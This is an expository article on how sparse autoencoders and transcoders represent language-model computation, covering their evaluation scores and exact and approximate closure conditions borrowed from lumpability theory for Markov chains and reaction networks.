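# When sparse autoencoders and transcoders faithfully represent what a neural network computes

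## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders compute, and how they are scored

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train to help interpret a larger one. A language model's intermediate results are long vectors of numbers, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a short list of active variables, many of which people can label with a phrase such as "Polish surnames". A transcoder uses a similar list to predict the output of one layer of the model. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal steps produce its behaviour, and some AI developers use them in safety audits.

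Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are useful only to the extent that the readable list is a fair substitute for the original numbers. In any simplified model, a reduced set of variables can match the system closely at one moment and still lack closure, meaning that the variables' present values do not determine their next ones. For neural networks, the list can be a fair substitute in several senses, and the usual scores measure different ones.

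### The network under study

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

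The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. These equations leave out a rescaling step called normalisation, which matters later.

Each layer maps one state to the next, $h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, and a final readout turns the last state into a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the vector at one point in the network for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 20 or the output of an MLP.

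### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, encodes it as a code $z$ with $M$ entries, and decodes the code back to an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent and corresponds to one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a fixed direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

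The code is much wider than the activation ($M \gg n$) because of superposition, the conjecture that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the studied network itself uses. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions to store additional features with a little interference, provided that few features are active at once. If so, a complete list needs an entry for every feature, and almost all entries should be zero for any given token. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot produce this list, because they never find more directions than there are dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary methods can yield interpretable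 latents even where it is absent.

Width alone would achieve nothing, since a wide code without further constraint could simply copy the activation. The work lies in the function $\sigma$ and the training loss, whose general form is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

where $S$ penalises codes with many active latents and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Early SAEs used the sum of the latents' values for $S$. That penalty has a side effect called shrinkage: it charges for large values as well as for many values, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a latent should be active.

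Two later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. It describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on the residual stream of GPT-4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Its JumpReLU function leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The encoder often produces a small positive value for a latent that should be off, and the threshold removes such values without lowering the correct ones, as subtracting a constant would. For JumpReLU, $S$ is the number of active latents. This count gives no gradient for training the threshold, so the paper uses entries close to the threshold to estimate the gradient of the average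 loss with respect to it.

None of this guarantees that a latent is a feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer the word "latent" partly because "feature" refers to several different ideas. There is also an empirical reason for caution, since two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents, according to Barez and colleagues.

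### What a transcoder adds

An SAE describes a network's state at one point. Researchers can train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output to get a readable list of latents for each, but an early latent still influences a later one through all of the MLP's thousands of neurons, and the strength of that influence varies from input to input. If researchers find that a "Polish surnames" latent activates some later latent in one sentence, they still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the link holds in other sentences.

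In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP itself. Their transcoder has the same form as an SAE, with a different target:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

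ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' values. The transcoder's input $x$ is the MLP's input, and its training target is the MLP's output. The transcoder is thus a candidate rule for computing the MLP's contribution to the next state.

This makes the links between latents much simpler. Along the direct path through the residual stream, latent $i$ in one layer contributes to latent $j$ in a later layer the amount

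$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the column of the decoder that belongs to $i$ and $e_j$ the row of the encoder that belongs to $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The product in brackets is a fixed number, the same for every input, and researchers can read it off the weights without running the model at all. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a small language model from OpenAI, Dunefsky and colleagues computed the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary. "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" were among the highest, from which they inferred that the latent responds mainly to Polish surnames.

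Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to the whole network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave each layer an encoder that reads the residual stream $x^\ell$, and let its latents contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

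Here $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Networks often repeat or amplify the same information over several layers, and a single cross-layer latent can cover all of them, which shortens the paths from input to output. On one analogy prompt, the average path took 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. However, the replacement model no longer has the same connections as the network. If the network really does pass a signal back and forth between layers, the cross-layer version hides it.

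A replacement model is the original network with transcoders in place of some or all of its MLP layers. It keeps the original attention layers, so it does not explain why the network moves information from one token to another. When the replacement model runs on its own, every transcoder after the first receives inputs distorted by earlier transcoders, and it was not trained on such inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a bigger change than the field noticed at the time. SAEs model representation, so any set of latents that makes the activations understandable is valid. Those latents may be awkward for understanding the computation, but they will not mislead. A transcoder instead models computation, and it can be accurate on ordinary inputs while computing its outputs differently from the network.

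### The scores

Two scores look at the activation alone. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's mean squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstruction score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always predicting the average. Interpretability researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. For a transcoder, the score uses the MLP's output in place of $x$. The other score is $L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0$, the average number of active latents per token.

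Neither reconstruction error nor $L_0$ means much without the other. Principal component analysis, a baseline in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025), reconstructs activations perfectly, but its $L_0$ is about equal to the number of dimensions, so the representation is no simpler. Even together, the two measures can mislead when the width is unrestricted. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with a single active latent by assigning a latent to every point in the space, but it would have no structure. Real results are far from both extremes. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model reached a normalised error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token. On the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active latents per token.

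Other scores measure behavioural divergence, the change in the model's output. The experimenter runs the model on some text, puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the new next-token probabilities $q$ with the original ones $p$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

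It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. "Loss recovered" uses the cross-entropy loss $H$ instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\mathrm{zero}} - H_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{H_{\mathrm{zero}} - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

$H_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation (setting the activation to zero). A score of 1 means the loss matches the original, and 0 means it is no better than under zero ablation. *SAEBench* also has a KL score on the same scale, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives as 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's KL divergence to that of zero ablation.

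The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, not on how it divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and "water" follows "Take the tablets with" in the test text. Suppose also that under zero ablation the model gives each token a probability of 25%.

| Next token | Original model | With reconstruction | Zero ablation |
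|---|---|---|---|
| water (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| food | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| milk | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| alcohol | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$ both before and after the replacement, so loss recovered is exactly 1. The KL divergence is $0.40\ln 40 - 0.01\ln 40 \approx 1.44$. Zero ablation has a KL divergence of only 0.41, so the KL score is about −2.5. By this measure, replacing the activation with its reconstruction does more damage than zeroing it.

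Averaging the loss over a lot of text partly helps. If "food" followed in 40% of such sentences, the loss in those cases would jump from 0.92 to 4.61, and this would show up in the average. If the text followed exactly the probabilities that the original model assigns, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so a reconstruction can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel in the average. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel this way.

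The zero-ablation baseline also inflates scores, because setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores high by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead report the increase in loss, which does not depend on that baseline.

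*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that these scores vary much more between different SAEs than from noise within each SAE's training run. The ratio of spread to noise was 14.2 for explained variance (1 minus FVU), 10.4 for the KL score and 8.4 for the cross-entropy score. Some other *SAEBench* scores were little better than chance at identifying the better SAE.

### Three claims that the scores do not settle together

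Good scores can suggest that the latents describe the activations well, that the model's output changes little when the sparse autoencoder's or transcoder's output replaces the original activations, and that the replacement is computed by the same mechanism as the original. These are separate claims, and one can be true when another is false.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances 99 and 1, and an SAE reproduces the first perfectly but replaces the second with its average. Its FVU is 0.01, but if later layers use only the second coordinate, the SAE has lost everything that matters to the output. Conversely, an SAE can have a high FVU without affecting the output if its errors lie in directions that later layers ignore.

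Good scores on both measures are still weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary ReLU SAEs with versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The constrained versions scored close to the fully trained ones on cross-entropy and KL, and sometimes scored better.

The claim about mechanism is the hardest to check because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as different sorting algorithms do. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a stand-in from transcoders, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed, and add each layer's reconstruction error back in as a constant. The stand-in then matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, however poor the transcoders are, so the match is no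 evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore define mechanistic faithfulness by the effects of interventions. They change an internal variable by the same amount in both models and compare what happens downstream.

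## When a smaller description reproduces a system exactly

A list of active latents can replace an activation only if it contains enough information to determine what the network does next. Chemists and probability theorists studied this problem long before language models existed, in systems with too many variables to track individually. They call a map from the full state to a smaller set of variables a lumping, and they have exact conditions under which changes in the smaller set depend only on its current values.

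### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that jumps between states, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in now. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, use the weather in the Land of Oz as an example:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

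Someone who cares only whether a day is nice can merge rain and snow into "bad". The probability that the next day is nice is 1/4 after rain and 1/4 after snow, so it is 1/4 after any bad day. The resulting two-state chain is enough to answer every question about nice and bad days exactly. For example, the average wait for a nice day during bad weather is four days in both the original chain and the two-state one.

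Merging nice and snow into "no rain" doesn't work. Rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but follows snow with probability 1/4, so the forecast after a "no rain" day depends on earlier days. If yesterday was rainy and today is not, the chance of rain tomorrow is 3/8. If the last rain was two days ago, it is 3/10, because Oz never has two nice days in a row, so today is more likely to be snowy.

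Kemeny and Snell prove that a chain is lumpable for a given grouping if and only if, for any two groups $A$ and $B$, every state in $A$ has the same total probability of moving into $B$. Later authors call this strong lumpability, because the reduced chain is correct from any starting point.

Kemeny and Snell also describe weak lumpability, where the reduced chain is correct only from some starting points. One of their examples has states 1, 2 and 3, and merges 2 and 3. State 2 never leads to state 1, while state 3 does so with probability 7/8, so the chain fails the test. But if state 3 starts out twice as likely as state 2, it stays twice as likely at every later step. The merged state then leads to state 1 with a constant probability of 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12. The reduced chain works only because the merged states keep their usual proportions, so it fails if the chain starts in state 3 for certain.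 A rule fitted to a language model's latents on ordinary text could succeed for the same reason.

### Lumping differential equations

Chemists usually work with differential equations, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, where $x$ lists $n$ quantities and $\dot{x}$ lists their rates of change. A linear lumping replaces them with $m$ weighted sums, $y = Lx$. It is exact if there is a function $g$ such that, for every $x$,

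$$L f(x) = g(Lx)$$

The left side is the true rate of change of $y$, computed from the full state. The right side uses $y$ alone. Ovchinnikov, Pérez Verona and colleagues (2020), in *CLUE*, give a small example:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (x_2 + 2x_3)^2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 4x_3 - 2x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

Take $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2 + 2x_3$. Then $\dot{y}_1 = y_2^2$, and

$$\dot{y}_2 = (4x_3 - 2x_1) + 2(x_1 + x_2) = 2x_2 + 4x_3 = 2y_2$$

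The $x_1$ terms cancel, so two variables are enough. For example, the states $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$ both have $y = (1, 2)$. In the first, $x_2$ is falling at a rate of 2, and in the second it is rising at a rate of 2, but $y_1$ and $y_2$ each grow at a rate of 4 in both states. The starting value of $y$ is enough to predict $x_1$ for as long as the equations hold, without knowing $x_2$ and $x_3$ separately.

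Checking a proposed $L$ is easy, but finding one takes a different form of the condition. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of $f$, the matrix of its derivatives. Differentiating both sides of $Lf(x) = g(Lx)$ gives

$$L J(x) = Dg(Lx)\, L$$

where $Dg$ is the Jacobian of $g$. So every row of $LJ(x)$ must be a weighted sum of the rows of $L$, whatever the value of $x$. In the language of linear algebra, the row space of $L$ is invariant under every Jacobian. The converse also holds: if a change in $x$ is invisible to $L$, the invariance ensures that it leaves $Lf(x)$ alone too, so $Lf(x)$ depends only on $y$. According to *Lumping of reaction networks* (2026), Wei and Kuo established the condition for a class of linear reaction systems, and Li and Rabitz extended it to nonlinear ones.

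CLUE turns the condition into an algorithm for constrained lumping. The user names the observables, which are the quantities the reduced system must preserve, and the algorithm adds only what is needed to preserve them. In the example, the first row of $J(x)$ is $(x_2 + 2x_3)$ times $(0, 2, 4)$, the second is $(-2, 0, 4)$, and the third is $(1, 1, 0)$.

Suppose the observable is $x_1$, so that $L$ starts with the single row $(1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying this row by $J(x)$ gives $(x_2 + 2x_3)\,(0, 2, 4)$, which is not a multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$, so the algorithm adds $(0, 2, 4)$ to $L$. Multiplying the new row by $J(x)$ gives $(0, 4, 8)$, a multiple of $(0, 2, 4)$, so the algorithm stops with two rows. To cover every $x$ at once, it splits $J(x)$ into a few constant matrices and checks each one.

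Whether the system can be reduced depends on which observable must be preserved. A smaller system can preserve $x_1$, but preserving $x_2$ takes all three variables, because the starting row $(0, 1, 0)$ leads to $(-2, 0, 4)$, which leads to a third row independent of the first two.

For a fixed grouping of states, a Markov chain with randomly chosen probabilities is lumpable with probability zero, as Geiger (2022) notes in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*. But real systems are not random, and *Lumping of reaction networks* reports that more than 64% of the models in BioModels, a database of biological models, admit an exact lumping. For instance, if a protein has several binding sites that react in the same way, the total numbers of bound and unbound sites can replace a list of every combination. The reduction can still be modest. In one model of a cell-surface receptor,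 Leguizamon-Robayo, Jiménez-Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks*, needed 19 of the original 24 variables to preserve one observable exactly.

### Closure as a statement about prediction

Lumpability compares rules for how states change. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) instead defines three versions of closure in terms of prediction. Its motivating example is a computer that executes `c = a + b`. The new value of `c` depends on `a` and `b` but not on how the transistors store them, so the program is a closed description of part of what the hardware does.

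Let $X_t$ be the full state at time $t$ and $Z_t$ the reduced one. The reduced process has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full past does:

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The reduced process $Z$ is causally closed if every difference in the history of $X$ that matters for forecasting $Z$ is visible in the history of $Z$. More precisely, we group full histories of $X$ into classes that give the same forecast for the future of $Z$, then group histories of $Z$ in the same way. Causal closure means that the two sets of classes match one to one.

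Computational closure is defined by grouping full histories that give the same forecast for $X$ itself. These classes and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that predicts $X$. The reduced process $Z$ is computationally closed if merging states of that machine yields the corresponding machine for $Z$.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When $Z_t$ is a function of the present state $X_t$ alone, either of them also implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply them. The weakly lumpable chain is a counterexample. Started in its usual proportions, it reduces to a proper two-state machine, so it is computationally closed. When the chain is in state 2 or 3, the reduced machine gives a probability of 7/12 for moving to state 1, but the probability is 0 from state 2 and 7/8 from state 3. Knowing the full state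 therefore improves the prediction, so informational closure fails.

Strong lumpability rules this out, since every state in a group then gives the same forecast. For the general case, Rosas and colleagues show that a process has causally closed reductions exactly when its history classes are strongly lumpable. Computational closure needs only weak lumpability, and it can fail if the states shift away from their usual distribution. Despite the word "causal", these definitions rest on forecasts. They support claims about interventions only if $X$ includes everything relevant and its transition probabilities still hold when someone intervenes.

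### Exact reductions of neural networks

The same idea applies to a neural network, where each layer is one step and the rule can differ from step to step. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a condition for merging neurons within a layer. Two neurons can share a group if they have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

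In Prabhakar's example, two neurons in one layer always take equal values. One neuron in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another receives them with weights 2 and 2. If the shared value is $v$, both next-layer neurons receive a total of $4v$ from the pair. Their remaining inputs also match, so they also always take equal values. The reduced network has one neuron in place of each pair, joined by a weight of 4, and produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

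This guarantee holds only when merged neurons have equal activations. They do for every input to the network, but an experimenter can set them to different values. Setting the first pair to 1 and 0 sends 1 to one neuron of the second pair and 2 to the other, and the reduced network cannot represent the difference. The condition is also very demanding, because merged neurons must in effect duplicate each other. Prabhakar observes that in many networks no exact reduction merges many neurons. *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2022) uses lumpability in a similar way to remove neurons without data or retraining.

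A smaller description could instead keep weighted sums of neurons that differ, but nonlinear functions usually prevent it from reproducing the system exactly. Suppose two neurons hold the values $(1, -1)$ or $(0, 0)$, and the description keeps only their sum, which is 0 in both cases. ReLU turns these states into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, whose sums are 1 and 0, so no rule can compute the new sum from the old one.

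By the Jacobian condition, a linear description that predicts a weighted sum of ReLU outputs must keep each neuron in that sum separately if every on–off pattern can occur. When no input is zero, the Jacobian of ReLU is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. With two neurons, multiplying the row $(1, 1)$ by the matrix for "first on, second off" gives $(1, 0)$, which CLUE's procedure would add to $L$. The same happens with more neurons.

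The argument depends on all the on/off patterns occurring. If both neurons are positive on every input, ReLU changes nothing, and the sum of their outputs equals the sum of their inputs. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) uses this. Its algorithm deletes neurons that are off for every permitted input. It also looks for always-on neurons whose incoming weights are linear combinations of other always-on neurons' weights, and merges them into those neurons.

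Closure can also hold for patterns spread over all the neurons, which is closer to what interpretability researchers hope to find. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, studies Hopfield networks, whose neurons take the values 1 and −1 and whose weights store a set of patterns. The input to each neuron depends on the present state only through its overlap with each stored pattern, apart from a small correction because no neuron connects to itself. The probabilities of the next state, and hence of the next overlaps, therefore depend on the present overlaps in the same way. A network of 400 neurons that stores three letters in every rotation and reflection has 24 overlaps, and their present values predict their future values almost as well as the states of all 400 neurons do. This is possible because the weights depend on only 24 directions of the state. A transformer's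 MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own input direction, so a small set of directions is not guaranteed to be enough.

### The condition for sparse autoencoders

No published work appears to have applied lumpability to sparse autoencoders or transcoders. The condition follows directly from the definitions, however. Let $F_\ell$ be layer $\ell$ of the network and $h$ the state that it receives, which must include every token position, since attention moves information between them. Let $E_{\ell-1}$ and $E_\ell$ be the encoders of SAEs trained before and after the layer. The latents are closed over this step if there is a rule $G_\ell$ such that

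$$E_\ell\big(F_\ell(h)\big) = G_\ell\big(E_{\ell-1}(h)\big)$$

for every $h$ in an agreed set, such as all the states that ordinary text produces. In words, running the layer and then encoding gives the same result as encoding first and applying the rule to the code. Equivalently, two states with the same code before the layer must have the same code after it.

The definition also applies to SAE encoders, which are nonlinear. *Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (Horstmeyer and Atay, 2016) develops the theory for smooth nonlinear maps. TopK and JumpReLU are not smooth at their thresholds, so the Jacobian test applies only away from those points. Suppose an activation has 768 entries and an SAE has 32 active latents. As long as the same latents stay active, the code consists of 32 linear functions of the activation, so small changes within a subspace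 of at least 736 dimensions leave it unchanged. Closure requires that the next layer's code also stay the same under any of these changes that ordinary text produces.

An SAE provides encoders but no rule $G_\ell$, and its training loss does not involve the next layer. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) train autoencoders to compress the state of a physical system, such as a robot, and also to make the next code more predictable. They point out that many full states share the same code, so one code generally has a set of possible next codes. The set shrinks to a single code if the latent space is a correct minimal realisation of the system, meaning that it has the fewest variables that can reproduce the observations exactly. They therefore add terms to the training loss that push the next code into a small predicted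 region.

An SAE's decoder does offer one way to build a rule: decode the code into $\hat{h}$, run the original layer on it, and encode the result. Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues list the linear version of this as a third equivalent condition for exact lumping, and for SAEs it suggests the test

$$E_\ell\big(F_\ell(\hat{h})\big) = E_\ell\big(F_\ell(h)\big)$$

If the two sides are equal for every $h$ in the agreed set, the latents are closed, because $\hat{h}$ depends only on the code. A difference between the two sides disproves closure only if $\hat{h}$ has the same code as $h$ and also belongs to the agreed set. The first requirement always holds in the linear theory, but encoding an SAE's reconstruction may not return the original code. The second can fail because a reconstruction may be unlike any activation that text produces. Even if the two sides were equal throughout the set, the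 rule would still be unreadable, since it consists of the original layer with a decoder before it and an encoder after it.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) tests one of the simplest readable rules, which only relabels latents by pairing each one in a layer with one in the next. The experimenters found the pairs without running the model on any data. When they skipped a layer and used the paired latents to approximate its output, the model's loss rose more than when they encoded and decoded the state before or after that layer. Relabelling therefore adds errors beyond those of reconstruction, though a more complicated rule might do better.

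Normalisation can also cause two activations with the same SAE code to lead to different next codes, even if no later neuron reads the directions the SAE leaves out. Before a transformer's attention and MLP parts read the residual stream, they divide it by a measure of its overall size, which includes the part the SAE leaves out. If that part is perpendicular to the reconstruction and makes up 20% of the squared length, the reconstruction is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ times as long as the original, and normalisation makes everything in it about 12% too large.

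### What a transcoder adds to the condition

A transcoder provides a rule, but only for the MLP. If it is exact, the MLP's output is a fixed linear function of the transcoder's code. The code may still not determine the next layer's code, because the residual stream carries the MLP's input forward along with its output.

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP exactly even if its code is not closed. For example, let the state be $(a, b)$, and let the MLP read $a$ and add $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ to the first coordinate. A transcoder with the single latent $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ reproduces this MLP exactly. Suppose the next layer's MLP reads $b$. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ both have $z = 1$, but the next MLP receives 0 in one case and 5 in the other, so $z$ does not determine its input.

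To restore closure, the description must include everything else in the residual stream: the initial token vector, the output of every earlier attention layer, and the transcoder codes of all earlier layers. A replacement model keeps all of these because it runs on the full residual stream. It replaces the MLPs' rules with simpler ones but does not reduce the size of the state.

The smaller description also needs a rule for attention. How much information attention moves between two positions depends on the residual stream at both, and a transcoder does not describe this dependence. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors for one prompt, so that the latents influence each other through fixed weights. But the frozen values come from running the original model on its full state, so they cannot be computed from the latents alone, and another prompt needs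 new ones.

### Why size must be part of the test

Closure is easy to achieve if nothing limits the description. If some function recovers $h$ exactly from the code, then recovering $h$, running the layer and encoding the result is always a valid rule. In the theory of lumping, this is the case $m = n$, which *Interpretable exact linear reductions via positivity* (2021) describes as a mere change of variables.

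An exact reduction can also keep too little. *Exact hierarchical reductions of dynamical models via linear transformations* (2023) notes that any linear conservation law gives an exact lumping with one variable. If the total amount of an enzyme never changes, we can predict that total perfectly without learning anything about the reaction. Rosas and colleagues give the example of pure noise, which is informationally closed because nothing else in the system helps to predict it. A latent that only records the token at a position could also be trivially closed, if the residual stream carries that information unchanged from layer to layer. We can prevent this by specifying which observables the reduction must preserve.

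Chemists can exclude the other extreme by requiring fewer variables. That requirement doesn't work for SAEs, because their codes have more entries than the activation and are smaller only in that few entries are active at once. Requiring sparsity is not enough either. The infinitely wide autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, which has one latent for every point, is as sparse as possible and satisfies closure exactly, using a table that gives the next latent for each current one.

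The same problem arises with ordinary SAEs and finite data. Latents take continuous values, so two different activations in a sample will almost never have identical codes. A table that maps each observed code to its successor therefore fits the sample perfectly, even if the SAE has captured nothing about the computation. A meaningful test has to limit the complexity of the mapping rule as well as the width of the code and the number of active latents, and check the rule on new inputs.

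The natural observable for a language model is the full distribution over next tokens, and reproducing it exactly leaves almost no room for a smaller description. The readout multiplies the final normalised activation by a matrix with one row per token. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so the matrix normally has full rank, and the output distribution then determines the normalised activation almost completely. Any code that determines the distribution exactly must therefore distinguish nearly all the final activations the model can produce. A smaller code is possible only if we choose a narrower observable, such as the difference in score between two candidate answers, or accept some error.

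## How errors grow when the description is only approximate

A reduced description can fail closure slightly and still be useful, as long as the small errors it makes at each step stay small in later steps. Mathematicians have proved bounds on how fast such errors grow in differential equations and Markov chains. The same argument works for the layers of a neural network, but for a large transformer the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. A better estimate must account for an error's direction as well as its size.

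### Measuring how far closure fails

The three-variable system from *CLUE* has an exact lumping to $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2 + 2x_3$, with $\dot{y}_1 = y_2^2$ and $\dot{y}_2 = 2y_2$. If we add the small term $0.05\,x_2x_3$ to $\dot{x}_1$, an exact reduction that preserves $x_1$ needs all three variables.

Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called the deviation:

$$\mathrm{dev}_L(f, x) = \lVert L f(\bar{L} L x) - L f(x) \rVert_2$$

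The matrix $L$ maps the full state $x$ to $y$. Many full states map to the same $y$, and the pseudoinverse $\bar{L}$ maps $y$ back to the one closest to zero. The deviation is the difference between the rate of change of $y$ at $\bar{L}y$ and at the true state $x$. The deviation is zero everywhere if and only if the lumping is exact.

At $x = (1, 1, 1)$, $y = (1, 3)$, and $\bar{L}$ maps this to the rebuilt state $(1, 0.6, 1.2)$. The true value of $\dot{x}_1$ is $9 + 0.05 = 9.05$. At the rebuilt state it is $9 + 0.05 \times 0.72 = 9.036$. The rate of $y_2$ is 6 at both states, so the deviation is 0.014.

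The deviation varies from state to state. It is 0 at $(1, 1, 2)$, which $\bar{L}$ rebuilds perfectly, and 1.4 at $(1, 10, 10)$. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the deviation along the system's whole path. Suppose it never exceeds $\eta$ between time 0 and time $T$, and the path and its rebuilt version stay in a bounded region where $f$ is smooth. Let $C$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$, meaning that the rates at two states differ by at most $C$ times the distance between the states. If the rows of $L$ are perpendicular and have length 1, Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues' theorem says that the reduced model's error $e(t)$ satisfies

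$$\lVert e(t) \rVert_2 \le \eta\,\frac{e^{CT} - 1}{C}$$

For a fixed $T$, halving the deviation halves the error bound. But the factor that multiplies $\eta$ grows exponentially with $T$. With $C = 1$, it is 1.7 at $T = 1$ and about 22,000 at $T = 10$. The paper describes the bound as often conservative, and its algorithm chooses a reduction by target size rather than by the bound.

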